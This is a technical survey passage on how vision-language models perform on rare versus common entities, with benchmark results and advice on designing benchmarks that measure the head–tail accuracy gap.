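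The visual search is often the weakest part. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about everyday surroundings, mostly with photographs from smart glasses. Its image database included 93.4% of the entities in the questions, but searching with the full photograph found the right one only 51.9% of the time. Cropping the photographs by hand raised this to 58.0%. The top 50 results of a web text search contained the necessary fact for an estimated 88.6% of the questions, so the text search was rarely the obstacle if the query named the right thing.

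This problem is probably worse for rare entities, because the CRAG-MM search uses CLIP, which is less accurate on concepts that were rare in its training data. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) also says that a main difficulty in Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek is telling similar-looking entities apart.

On InfoSeek, retrieval sometimes did worse than no retrieval on the least popular entities. Chen and colleagues compared PaLI-17B, which answered directly, with systems that first identified the entity with CLIP and then either asked PaLM or read Wikipedia. CLIP identified only 22.2% of the entities correctly. The retrieval systems did better on popular entities, but PaLI-17B was clearly ahead on the least popular ones, especially on questions about geography. It could often answer those from the landscape or building style, whereas a retrieval system that had identified the wrong entity looked up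 the wrong place. When the researchers supplied the correct entity, the score of the system that read Wikipedia rose from 18.2% to 45.6% on the questions written by people.

A database can also lack the entity. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, people sorted 1,200 failures on ViQuAE by cause. The entity was missing from the database in 26.0% of cases, and the search missed an existing entry in 12.1%. In another 8.2%, the system found the right text but still gave a wrong answer. The paper attributes the gap between popular and rare entities to the database because both systems have a similar gap. But both systems may also be bad at recognising rare entities, and the failure counts are not broken down by popularity.

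### Wrong names and declined answers

When a model doesn't recognise an entity, it can decline to answer, describe it in general terms, or guess a name. Accuracy counts all three as wrong. CRAG-MM instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a declined one and −1 for a wrong one. GPT-5 with web search was right on 63% of the single questions and wrong on 31%, for a score of 32%.

The next table applies this rule to Zhou and colleagues' WorldVQA results, which leave out pictures of people because some models refuse to identify them for privacy reasons.

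| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with wrong answers at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 | −4.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 59.8 | −23.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 | −38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 | −34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 | −53.0 |

Most of the models almost never declined to answer, and all of them gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5.2 had higher overall accuracy than GPT-5.1, but only because it attempted more questions. The two got 29.5% and 29.3% of their attempts right, respectively. When each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5.1 scores higher.

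Zhou and colleagues also prompted the models to give a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave 95% or more for over 85% of its answers. If its accuracy was still about 47%, at most 56% of those answers were right. The researchers then grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. The average gap was 37.9 points for Kimi K2.5, the best result, and 69.0 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

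The prompts may have contributed to these results. The main prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and the one about confidence also asked for a best guess. In TerraIncognita, the insect test described earlier, models could answer "Unknown", and several gave that answer far more often, though for familiar species as well as unfamiliar ones.

The WorldVQA figures combine common and rare entities, so they do not show whether models decline more often when an entity is rare. SnapNTell reports them separately, though for an older system. Without retrieval, that system answered 6.8% of the questions about the least popular entities correctly and the other 93.2% wrongly or partly wrongly, so it declined none. It also declined none of the questions about the most popular entities.

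## Which kinds of model hold up best

A model can hold up best on rare questions by having the highest tail accuracy or the smallest head–tail gap, and these two measures often favour different models. On GQA-OOD, for example, LXMERT had the best tail accuracy and BAN had the smallest gap. The definition of "rare" also varies between tests, so a fair comparison needs results for both kinds of model on the same test.

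### Pretraining and training from scratch

In the controlled comparison on GQA-OOD, pretraining raised the small LXMERT's tail accuracy by 4.6 points. It raised head accuracy slightly more, so the pretrained version did slightly worse on the gap between the two.

In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues studied pretraining by training models on one VQA dataset and testing them on another, which changes the images, questions and answers all at once. This measures how well a model performs on a new dataset, but it doesn't separate common questions from rare ones.

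The researchers used two second-generation models. ViLBERT takes image regions from an object detector and was pretrained on about 3 million captioned web images. ALBEF divides the image into patches and was pretrained on either 4 million or 14 million images. For each model, the researchers built one version that chooses from a list of frequent answers and one that writes its own. The table shows the accuracy of the ALBEF version that writes its own answers and was pretrained on 14 million images.

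| Trained on | Tested on VQA v2 (%) | Tested on GQA (%) | Tested on Visual Genome (%) | Tested on VizWiz (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 19.8 |
| GQA | 50.3 | 64.2 | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Visual Genome | 33.4 | 23.6 | 44.6 | 12.3 |
| VizWiz | 34.4 | 22.8 | 9.1 | 47.1 |

On every test, the model did best when it was trained on the same dataset, and it scored 5 to 41 points lower when it was trained on another. Some of these losses have simple explanations. Visual Genome has no yes-or-no questions, so a model trained on it has no examples of them to learn from. About 28% of VizWiz questions are unanswerable, often because the photograph is blurred or misses the object, and a model trained on the other datasets doesn't learn to recognise such cases. VizWiz also has only 20,523 training questions, compared with 443,757 in VQA v2.

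Missing answers explain only part of the loss. On VQA v2 questions whose answers were frequent in both VQA v2 and GQA, ALBEF scored 78.0% after training on VQA v2 and 62.9% after training on GQA.

Agrawal and colleagues also found larger losses on answers that made up a smaller share of the new training set. For this version of ALBEF, the rank correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. But they weighted each answer's loss by its number of test questions. An answer that is common in the original dataset has many test questions and also more room for its share to fall, so the weighting could produce part of the correlation by itself.

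Unfamiliar wording caused some errors on familiar answers. For questions with the answer "dog", ViLBERT trained on GQA was 47% less accurate on Visual Genome than on GQA. In GQA, these questions are usually about "What kind of animal" is in the picture, while in Visual Genome they may be worded "Who is holding the Frisbee?"

Pretraining helped in most of these conditions, though it lowered some scores for models then trained on VizWiz. With 4 million images, the median gain was 1.9 points for the ALBEF version that chooses answers and 4.9 for the one that writes them. The larger pretraining set added only another 0.1 and 0.6 points, respectively.

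On VQA-CP, where answer distributions differ between training and testing, pretraining again raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on the drop from VQA v2. The version that writes answers improved from 36.6% to 49.6%, and its drop shrank from 24.8 to 22.5 points. The version that chooses answers improved from 40.1% to 45.2%, but its drop grew from 23.9 to 25.1 points. CF-VQA, a method designed to correct language bias, scored 53.6% without such pretraining and dropped only 9.9 points. This result doesn't show that CF-VQA is the best choice for rare answers, since LM also did well on VQA-CP but badly on the tail of GQA-OOD.

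### Writing an answer and choosing one

A model that picks from a fixed list of answers cannot give a correct answer that is missing from the list. Comparing models only on questions whose answers were on both datasets' lists can show whether writing answers has any other advantage. The detailed results of Agrawal and colleagues allow this comparison for 12 combinations of training and test data. The ALBEF version that writes answers was more accurate on the unfamiliar dataset than the version that picks from a list in 11 of the 12. However, its accuracy fell less from the level it reached when trained on the test dataset itself in only 7. On VizWiz, its accuracy fell more than the other version's in all three combinations, because it had also done much better after training on VizWiz.

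For ViLBERT, by contrast, the version that chooses answers was more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations, though often by a small margin. Exact matching may explain this, because it penalizes a model that writes freely for giving a correct answer in different words, such as "pizza slices" for "pizza".

The researchers therefore had five people judge each of ViLBERT's answers and counted an answer as correct if at least four accepted it. This raised accuracy by up to 33.5 points, and the version that writes answers was then the more accurate one on all four test sets. Both versions still did worse on unfamiliar datasets, although the losses were smaller. Writing answers seems to have helped both models, but exact matching had hidden this advantage for ViLBERT.

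Today's vision-language models all generate their answers as text, but a prompt can still give them a list to choose from. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% when it named objects freely and a program matched its answer to the closest class name, but 43.4% when the prompt listed the classes. Half of the difference disappeared when the program also matched off-list answers. InternVL3.5 did better with the list (64.1%) than without it (59.2%). These scores cover all classes, so they don't show which method is better for rare ones.

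Models find it much easier to choose a name from a short list than to supply one. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, asked 18 open-weight models for the common names of organisms. On the same photographs, average accuracy was 3.9% when the models had to supply the name and 64.5% when they chose among four. Guessing would give 25%, and the wrong options could come from anywhere in the same taxonomic class, so a model might only have to tell a frog from a salamander.

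### Contrastive models and other encoders

Contrastive models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions. They can identify a species on their own or serve as the encoder in a larger model that writes the answer.

In *FishNet++*, Khan, Radwan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on photographs of fish. They classed the 11,809 species with only one or two pictures in the dataset as rare, and those with more as frequent. The contrastive models compared each photograph with descriptions of 35,133 species, while the others were asked which species it showed. The researchers then checked whether each answer got at least the genus right.

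| Model | Frequent species (%) | Rare species (%) | Genus, frequent species (%) | Genus, rare species (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.4 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| SigLIP | 2.6 | 0.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 14.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.2 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 1.2 | 34.2 | 14.1 |

GPT-4o had the best tail accuracy but also the largest gap. Among the open models, SigLIP did best on rare fish at both levels, although Qwen2.5-VL did better on frequent ones. With 16,367 photographs of rare species, even the difference between 0.5% and 0.2% is about 50 photographs. But SigLIP chose from a list that included the right description, so its lead on rare fish may come from the list as well as from contrastive training.

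Qwen2.5-VL located rare fish at least as well as frequent ones. Its boxes overlapped the correct ones by at least half for 95.2% of rare species and 91.5% of frequent species. But its knowledge of fish names was poor. Given only text, it could convert between common and scientific names for 3.6% of fish, compared with 40.0% of birds in another dataset.

None of this tests which encoder a vision-language model should use. Such a test would have to change the encoder while keeping the language model and training data the same, and score common and rare objects separately. No one appears to have published a test of this kind comparing contrastive encoders with others.

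Rayeed and colleagues tested three models with the same 8-billion-parameter language model and different encoders. Qwen3-VL gave the correct scientific name for 20.2% of the organisms, InternVL3.5 for 7.7% and Molmo 2 for 3.8%. Molmo 2 uses SigLIP 2, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started from the same network, so the large difference between these two models probably has more to do with later training than with the encoder they started from.

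### Larger and smaller models

The same biological test scores common and rare groups separately. Rayeed and colleagues took 100,000 images from the TreeOfLife-200M collection and asked for each organism's classification, from phylum to species. At each rank, they divided the groups into thirds by how many images the collection has of each.

| Model | Commonest third (%) | Rarest third (%) | Head–tail gap (points) |
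|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.3 | 24.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.6 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| BioCLIP-2 | 79.8 | 61.9 | 17.9 |

Size alone did not determine how well the models held up. Qwen3-VL-32B has four times as many parameters as the 8B version but was better only on the common groups. Among the general models in the table, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B did best on both tail accuracy and gap, although it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

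Rayeed and colleagues conclude that larger models improve mostly at broad taxonomic ranks. InternVL3's 38B version scored 18.7 points higher than its 8B version on class and 6.5 points higher on scientific name. The proportional gain, however, was larger for scientific name, where accuracy rose by about half, from 12.4% to 18.9%, compared with just over a third for class. The 38B version also has a much larger encoder, so the gains may come from the encoder, the language model or both. When Qu and Xie enlarged only LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the gap between usual and unusual word combinations shrank slightly.

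On unusual satellite images, increasing model size helped most among the small models. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models on 10,738 images related to the military. The average score rose from 44.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B to 62.8% for the 4B version, but only from 66.3% to 69.6% between the instruction-tuned 8B and 235B versions. The test has no ordinary scenes for comparison, so it can't measure how much accuracy falls on unusual ones.

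### Specialists and general models

BioCLIP-2, a contrastive model trained on biological images, beat the general models in the table on both measures. Its accuracy on the rarest third was more than twice that of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and its gap was 13 points smaller.

The comparison favours BioCLIP-2 because it trained on TreeOfLife-200M, the source of the test images. It also chose from a list of the species in that collection, while the other models had to supply names themselves. The list was long, though, with roughly a million labels. The researchers measured rarity by counts in BioCLIP-2's own training data, so its 17.9-point gap shows that specialised training did not remove the disadvantage of rare groups.

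*Beyond Naming Accuracy* (2026) compares BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, with a general CLIP model when both choose from a list of names. On the Rare Species dataset, BioCLIP-2 scored 65.5% and the general model 38.3%. Writing the names differently changed these scores to 77.7% and 9.7%. BioCLIP-2's lead grew from 27 to 68 points on the same photographs, so much of it depends on which names a model has learned. The test has no comparison group of common species, so it cannot show how much accuracy falls on rare ones.

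The original BioCLIP, a specialist model, did no better than CLIP on rare fish. Both scored 0.2% on rare species, and BioCLIP was slightly worse at identifying their genus (3.2% compared with 3.8%). Khan and colleagues matched photographs with paragraphs of description, which may have suited BioCLIP less well than matching them with a list of names.

Further training can turn a general model into a specialist. Training on fish data raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on frequent species from 6.2% to 37.0%. BEiT, a vision network trained on the same data, did better on species (43.4%) but worse on families (58.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen2.5-VL). These figures do not cover the rare species, which the training set left out.

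### Multimodal models and detectors on LVIS

Detection tests whether a model can find a rare object when given the object's name. An open-set detector, such as Grounding DINO, takes category names as text and draws a box around each matching object. Vision-language models can do the same by writing the box coordinates.

*Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* introduces Rex-Omni, a 3-billion-parameter model built from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained to locate objects. Its developers compared it with other models on COCO and on LVIS, which has many more categories, including many rare ones. They averaged the F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and wrong boxes, over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Under a loose rule, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. A strict rule requires 95%.

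| Model | COCO, loose rule (F1) | LVIS, loose rule (F1) | LVIS, strict rule (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 69.8 | 47.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.0 | 57.7 | 17.6 |
| Rex-Omni | 72.0 | 64.3 | 20.7 |
| SEED1.5-VL | 71.3 | 65.6 | 19.5 |

Under the loose rule, Grounding DINO scored 22 points lower on LVIS than on COCO, while the three vision-language models scored 6 to 8 points lower. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trailed Grounding DINO on COCO but led it by 10 points on LVIS. Under the strict rule, Grounding DINO scored highest on LVIS, so its boxes were more precise when it found the object.

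The developers attribute the advantage on LVIS to the stronger language understanding of vision-language models. This is plausible because a detector with a small text encoder may not capture what an unusual category name means. But they did not test this explanation separately, and the models also differ in training data. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, another vision-language model, scored only 32.0 on LVIS under the loose rule, well below Grounding DINO.

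The study tested detection rather than question answering. Its prompts named only categories present in the picture, so a model had to find a bollard but never had to produce the word "bollard" or choose between it and "traffic light". The study also has no separate scores for rare and common categories within LVIS. The difference between COCO and LVIS scores is only a rough substitute, because LVIS includes many common categories too.

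### The newest models

No published test appears to report both head and tail accuracy for current models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among the models compared here that have both scores, the newest closed model is GPT-4o (2024) and the newest open-weight models are from the Qwen3-VL family (2025). Rayeed and colleagues tested no closed models and did not let models reason in writing before answering.

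The results for somewhat newer closed models cover only rare material. On the military satellite images, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 71.4%, GPT-5.4 64.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 62.6%. The older GPT-4o scored 69.6%, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-235B. These averages may contain an error, because each of the five closed models has the same score for calculating areas as for the whole test. Lai and colleagues also call the scenes rare without counting how often they appear in any training data.

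Other recent tests do not compare common objects with rare ones. In *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% and Qwen3.5-122B 54.2% on questions that require both visual detail and outside knowledge. Ogata and colleagues tested even newer models on newly described species, but did not run the same test on familiar species.

The last table gives the scores for each comparison in the order in which it lists the models.

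| Comparison | Test | Tail accuracy (%) | Head–tail gap (points) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LXMERT: from scratch; pretrained | GQA-OOD | 42.9; 47.5 | 6.6; 7.2 | 2021 |
| ALBEF: choosing answers; writing them | Four VQA datasets | Not measured | Not measured | 2022 |
| SigLIP; Qwen2.5-VL; GPT-4o | FishNet++, species | 0.5; 0.2; 1.2 | 2.1; 6.0; 16.7 | 2025 |
| SigLIP; Qwen2.5-VL; GPT-4o | FishNet++, genus | 8.6; 5.1; 14.1 | 6.2; 13.1; 20.1 | 2025 |
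| Grounding DINO; Rex-Omni | LVIS (detection) | Not reported separately | Not reported | 2025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B; Qwen3-VL-32B | Bio-VQA, the test by Rayeed and colleagues | 24.6; 24.5 | 34.6; 36.8 | 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B; BioCLIP-2 | Bio-VQA | 29.5; 61.9 | 31.1; 17.9 | 2026 |
| General CLIP; BioCLIP-2 | Rare Species, first way of writing names | 38.3; 65.5 | No common group | 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash; GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RRS-10K | 71.4; 64.0; 62.6 | No common group | 2026 |

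## How to build a benchmark that shows the gap

Many of the tests described so far either cover only rare material or compare groups of questions that differ in more than rarity. A benchmark that shows the head–tail gap needs both common and rare questions, matched as closely as possible in everything else.

### What to count and where to divide it

The count should come from the tested models' training data. For an open vision-language model, that means both the pretraining captions and the instruction-tuning data, preferably counted separately because an object can be common in one and rare in the other.

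The training data of closed models isn't available to count, so an open collection has to stand in for it. *GuessBench* (2025), which uses pictures of things built in the video game Minecraft, counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. GPT-4o was more accurate on the more frequent answers, with a correlation of 0.85 or 0.77 depending on how the questions were grouped. As with PMI, these are correlations over group averages, so they are weak evidence about single questions. The rarest entities also differ from one measure of popularity to another, so it is safer to call an object rare only if two independent counts agree.

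The benchmark should record the frequency of each combination and of its parts, because a model can often handle an unusual combination of, say, a colour and an object if both are familiar. Kamath and colleagues point out that familiar parts are not enough for words such as "before", since "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined unfamiliar material by collecting images for 560 phrases and using CLIP to remove the images that resembled common ImageNet categories. This measures how unusual an image is according to one version of CLIP, not how rarely its subject occurred in training.

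The size of the gap depends on where the benchmark divides rare objects from common ones. If accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in frequency, the gap will be 10 points when the two groups' typical frequencies differ by a factor of 10, and 20 points when they differ by a factor of 100. Gaps from benchmarks with different cut-offs are therefore not comparable. GQA-OOD's cut-off is a multiple of the average count per answer, which has the advantage that it can be adjusted. Whatever rule the builders use, they should fix it before they test any model. Leaving out objects of intermediate frequency also helps, because a small counting error then cannot move an object from the rare group to the common one.

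### VQA-CP, where methods exploited the split

A benchmark can change which answers are common in training instead of sorting the test questions. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues did this with VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors", in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017). They pooled the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped those with the same opening words and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white".

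A program then assigned each group to either the training set or the test set, so that no combination of opening words and answer appeared in both. It chose the training groups to cover as many of the test set's words as possible, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training. The training set has about 438,000 questions, and the test set has about 220,000. In a version made from the original VQA dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

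Every model tested did much worse on the new split. MCB's accuracy fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3%, and the accuracy of a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for each question type fell from 32.1% to 8.8%.

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether a method reduces language bias. But in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found three faults in how researchers used it.

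The most serious problem was that methods exploited the way the split had been made. Because whole groups of questions went to one side or the other, answers that were common in training tended to be rare in testing, and vice versa. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that guesses answers at random, in inverse proportion to their training counts. If 80 training questions of some type have the answer "yes" and 20 have "no", it answers "no" 80% of the time. It uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the image. Yet it scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than any published method in the comparison, though it scored almost zero on all other questions.

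VQA-CP also has no validation set, the separate set of questions developers normally use to choose a model's settings. Most developers chose settings on the test set instead. This inflates scores on any benchmark, but especially on VQA-CP, because the best settings for its test set differ so much from the best settings for its training data.

The third fault was that developers checked whether a method had damaged ordinary accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing the new copy there. VQA v2 has more balanced answers, so a method that works by reversing common and rare answers does less harm on it. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple method that trains BUTD to give the correct answer a low score when the question comes with a random image. With its settings chosen on the test set, the method raised BUTD's VQA-CP score from 38.8% to 55.4%. It appeared to lower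 ordinary accuracy by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2, but it lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, where no retraining was needed.

They recommend always holding out such a set and judging methods mainly on questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number. They also recommend that future benchmarks include several kinds and degrees of change between training and testing.

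GQA-OOD avoids much of this. It scores the same trained model on questions with common answers (the head) and questions with rare answers (the tail), so a loss on common answers is visible. The validation questions are also split this way, so developers can choose settings for rare answers without using the test set.

However, the validation and test tails follow the same rule, so settings chosen on one will suit the other but may not suit rare objects or unusual pairs in general. A developer who knows the rule can still design a method around it. A stronger test would use different material for the two sets, such as rare animals for validation and rare tools for testing.

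### Matching the questions for difficulty and size

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about large objects correctly and 60% of those about small objects, regardless of how common the objects are. If 80% of the common objects in a test are large but only 40% of the rare ones are, the model scores 76% on questions about common objects and 68% on questions about rare ones, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from size.

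Real effects of size can be larger than this. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) divided questions from TextVQA by how much of the picture the answer occupied. Accuracy was lower on small answers than on large ones by 24 points for BLIP-2, 23 for InstructBLIP, 12 for Qwen-VL and 11 for LLaVA-1.5. Cropping the pictures by hand raised accuracy most on the small and medium answers, so part of the difficulty was seeing the detail. *CIVET* (2025) varied object size in controlled images and found that smaller objects lowered accuracy in most cases.

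Each question about a rare object should therefore be matched with one about a common object, with the same question type, a similar object size and the same number of possible answers. The wrong answers should also be equally easy to confuse with the right one. A rare snake should be paired with a common snake that also has close lookalikes, since a horse would be much easier to identify. If exact matching leaves too few questions, the builders can calculate accuracy separately for each combination of size and question type, then average the results with the same weights for both groups. In the example above, this weighting reduces the gap to zero.

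To check that the two groups are matched, people can answer the questions with reference photographs and names for all the objects. If they do equally well on both groups, the questions about rare objects are probably not visually harder. Matching the groups by the accuracy of existing models would remove the gap that the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Which question format to use

An open question such as "What is this animal?" requires the model to recognize the animal and recall its name, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick the name from a list. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that accuracy on the same images was 12 to 28 points lower with open questions than with multiple choice. Part of the difference may come from answers that describe a plant disease correctly without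 using the dataset's name for it.

The question format may also change which model looks best. In *PathOPEN* (2026), a test on microscope images of tissue, Patho-R1 ranked first of six models on multiple-choice questions but fifth on open questions, while LLaVA-Med ranked fifth on multiple choice and second on open questions. With only six models, the two rankings could be more closely related than these two results suggest, but the reversals are a good reason to report the formats separately.

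It helps to ask three questions about each picture of a rare object: an open question about the object's name, a multiple-choice question about the name, and a question about something visible, such as the object's colour. A model that fails only the first probably has a problem with naming. The wrong options in the multiple-choice question should be about as rare as the correct one. Otherwise, a model could find the answer by choosing the only unfamiliar word, or lose points by avoiding it.

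### Blind baselines for both groups

Recent models can answer many questions without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks, some based on video, without telling the models. The four models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of this is luck, because a model that normally scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its score by guessing at random.

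Models were markedly less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was removed without changing the prompt. A baseline that uses a guessing prompt therefore understates how much of the normal score comes from text. It is safer to keep the prompt from the main test and remove only the image.

A model could also learn to exploit patterns in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this by splitting a test into five parts. They trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing once. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. One pattern a model could exploit there is that more than half of the counting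 questions have the answer "2".

The same training did not help on MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, evidently by using prior knowledge. A benchmark needs both checks because each can miss problems that the other finds.

Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions because their answers were easy to predict. For a model trained on similar questions, the difference between its scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 points.

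Removing questions that a model can answer without the image is risky in a benchmark for the head–tail gap. Common answers are easier to guess, so this pruning would remove mainly common questions and leave the harder ones, which would shrink the gap. It is better to keep the questions and report blind (question-only) accuracy separately for the head and the tail. On GQA-OOD, the blind LSTM had a larger gap than LXMERT, so a gap can exist even when a model never sees the image.

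### How many questions are enough

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For the 1,063 tail questions in the GQA-OOD test set, with accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points and the margin is 3.0 points either way.

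The true margin is wider because those questions share 330 images, and a model that misreads an image may get every question about it wrong. With about 3.2 questions per image and a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same image, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2.2 × 0.2, or 1.44, and the margin becomes 3.6 points. If all the answers about an image were right or wrong together, the sample would in effect be only 330 observations, and the margin would be at least 5.4 points.

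*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate the correct standard error from the data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 points from the simple formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

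Because questions about the same object are related, a thousand questions about 20 rare objects measure accuracy on those 20 fairly precisely, but accuracy on rare objects in general much less precisely. Adding new objects is then more useful than adding questions about the same ones.

The gap is a difference between two groups, so it has a larger error than either score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

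n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ δ²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a 5-point gap with both accuracies near 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 independent questions in each group. With the moderate correlation assumed above, the requirement rises to about 2,270 per group. Detecting a 10-point gap takes a quarter as many questions.

By the same formula, the GQA-OOD test set, with 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions, can reliably detect only a gap of about 5.5 points or more. This figure doesn't allow for questions that share an image. At least 307 of the 388 images have questions in both groups, so differences in difficulty between images may partly cancel out when one group's accuracy is subtracted from the other's. Resampling whole images, with all their questions, accounts for both the shared images and this cancellation.

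Comparing two models requires fewer questions if both answer the same ones. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference between them. If d is the share of questions that only one of the two gets right, the number needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Detecting a 5-point difference in tail accuracy at d = 20% takes about 620 questions, compared with 1,570 if each model had its own set. At the same rate of disagreement, the 1,063 questions in the GQA-OOD tail are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 3.8 points or more, so LXMERT's 1.8-point lead over MMN there could easily be chance.

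Pairing, or testing two models on the same questions, makes it easier to show that one has a smaller gap than the other. It does not reduce the number of questions needed to measure one model's gap, because that model's head and tail scores come from different questions. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models' gaps takes about 1,260 questions in each group if the models disagree on 20% of them. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does such calculations and can account for models that tend to get the same questions wrong.

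### Why wrong labels collect in rare categories

Labelling errors alone can make a model appear less accurate on rare objects. If a collection has 10,000 photographs of horses and 100 of reindeer, annotators might label every reindeer correctly but mistake one horse in 200 for a reindeer. The reindeer category would then contain 100 reindeer and 50 horses. A model that names every animal correctly would score 100% on the photographs labelled as horses and 67% on those labelled as reindeer, a gap of 33 points.

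Error rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to rarity, such as label quality. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found wrong or unusable labels on about 10.5% of images in a collection of scanned documents, but on 31.3% of those labelled as letters. These rates varied more than 20-fold between categories, so a model's scores on different categories were not comparable.

Selecting questions that models get wrong, as a way to find rare or difficult cases, raises the share of wrong reference answers, because a model also fails when the reference answer is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet images that people had relabelled. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. On VQA v2, Guo counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators had given it. This was the case for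 19% of all questions and 66% of those that six vision-language models all failed. A disputed answer may still be right, but it is a weak basis for scoring a model.

Manual checking can keep invalid questions out of a benchmark. AdVQA consists of questions chosen because they fooled models, but it excludes those that annotators judged invalid. Only 10.5% of its answers were disputed, a smaller share than in VQA v2.

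The harder part of the benchmark by Luo and colleagues has a similar risk. They selected 14,285 images that CLIP matched poorly with their assigned phrases. All 37 models they tested did worse on these images than on the full set of 30,752. The images may show the concepts in unusual ways, but some may not show them at all, because the initial manual check removed only unusable files, not wrong results from web searches.

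Missing labels cause wrong recorded answers to questions about whether an object is present. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most annotation errors in detection datasets were objects without a box, many of them small. If a program writes questions from such labels, it will record "no" as the correct answer when it asks about an unlabeled object that is in the picture. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a test that asks whether objects are present, and some of the best-ranked models fell to the bottom of the ranking.

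Label errors also pass from one benchmark to the next. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) traced wrong ImageNet labels into test sets derived from ImageNet. Anyone who builds on existing labels should therefore have people who haven't seen the models' answers check equal numbers of head and tail questions, and should report the error rate for each group.

### Test images in the training data

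Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, used CLIP features to search LAION-400M for identical and nearly identical copies of images from common test sets. They found copies of 4.59% of the COCO test images and 10.67% of the OpenImages test images. The real figures are probably higher, because the search was designed to avoid false matches and missed most copies that had been cropped, recoloured or otherwise changed.

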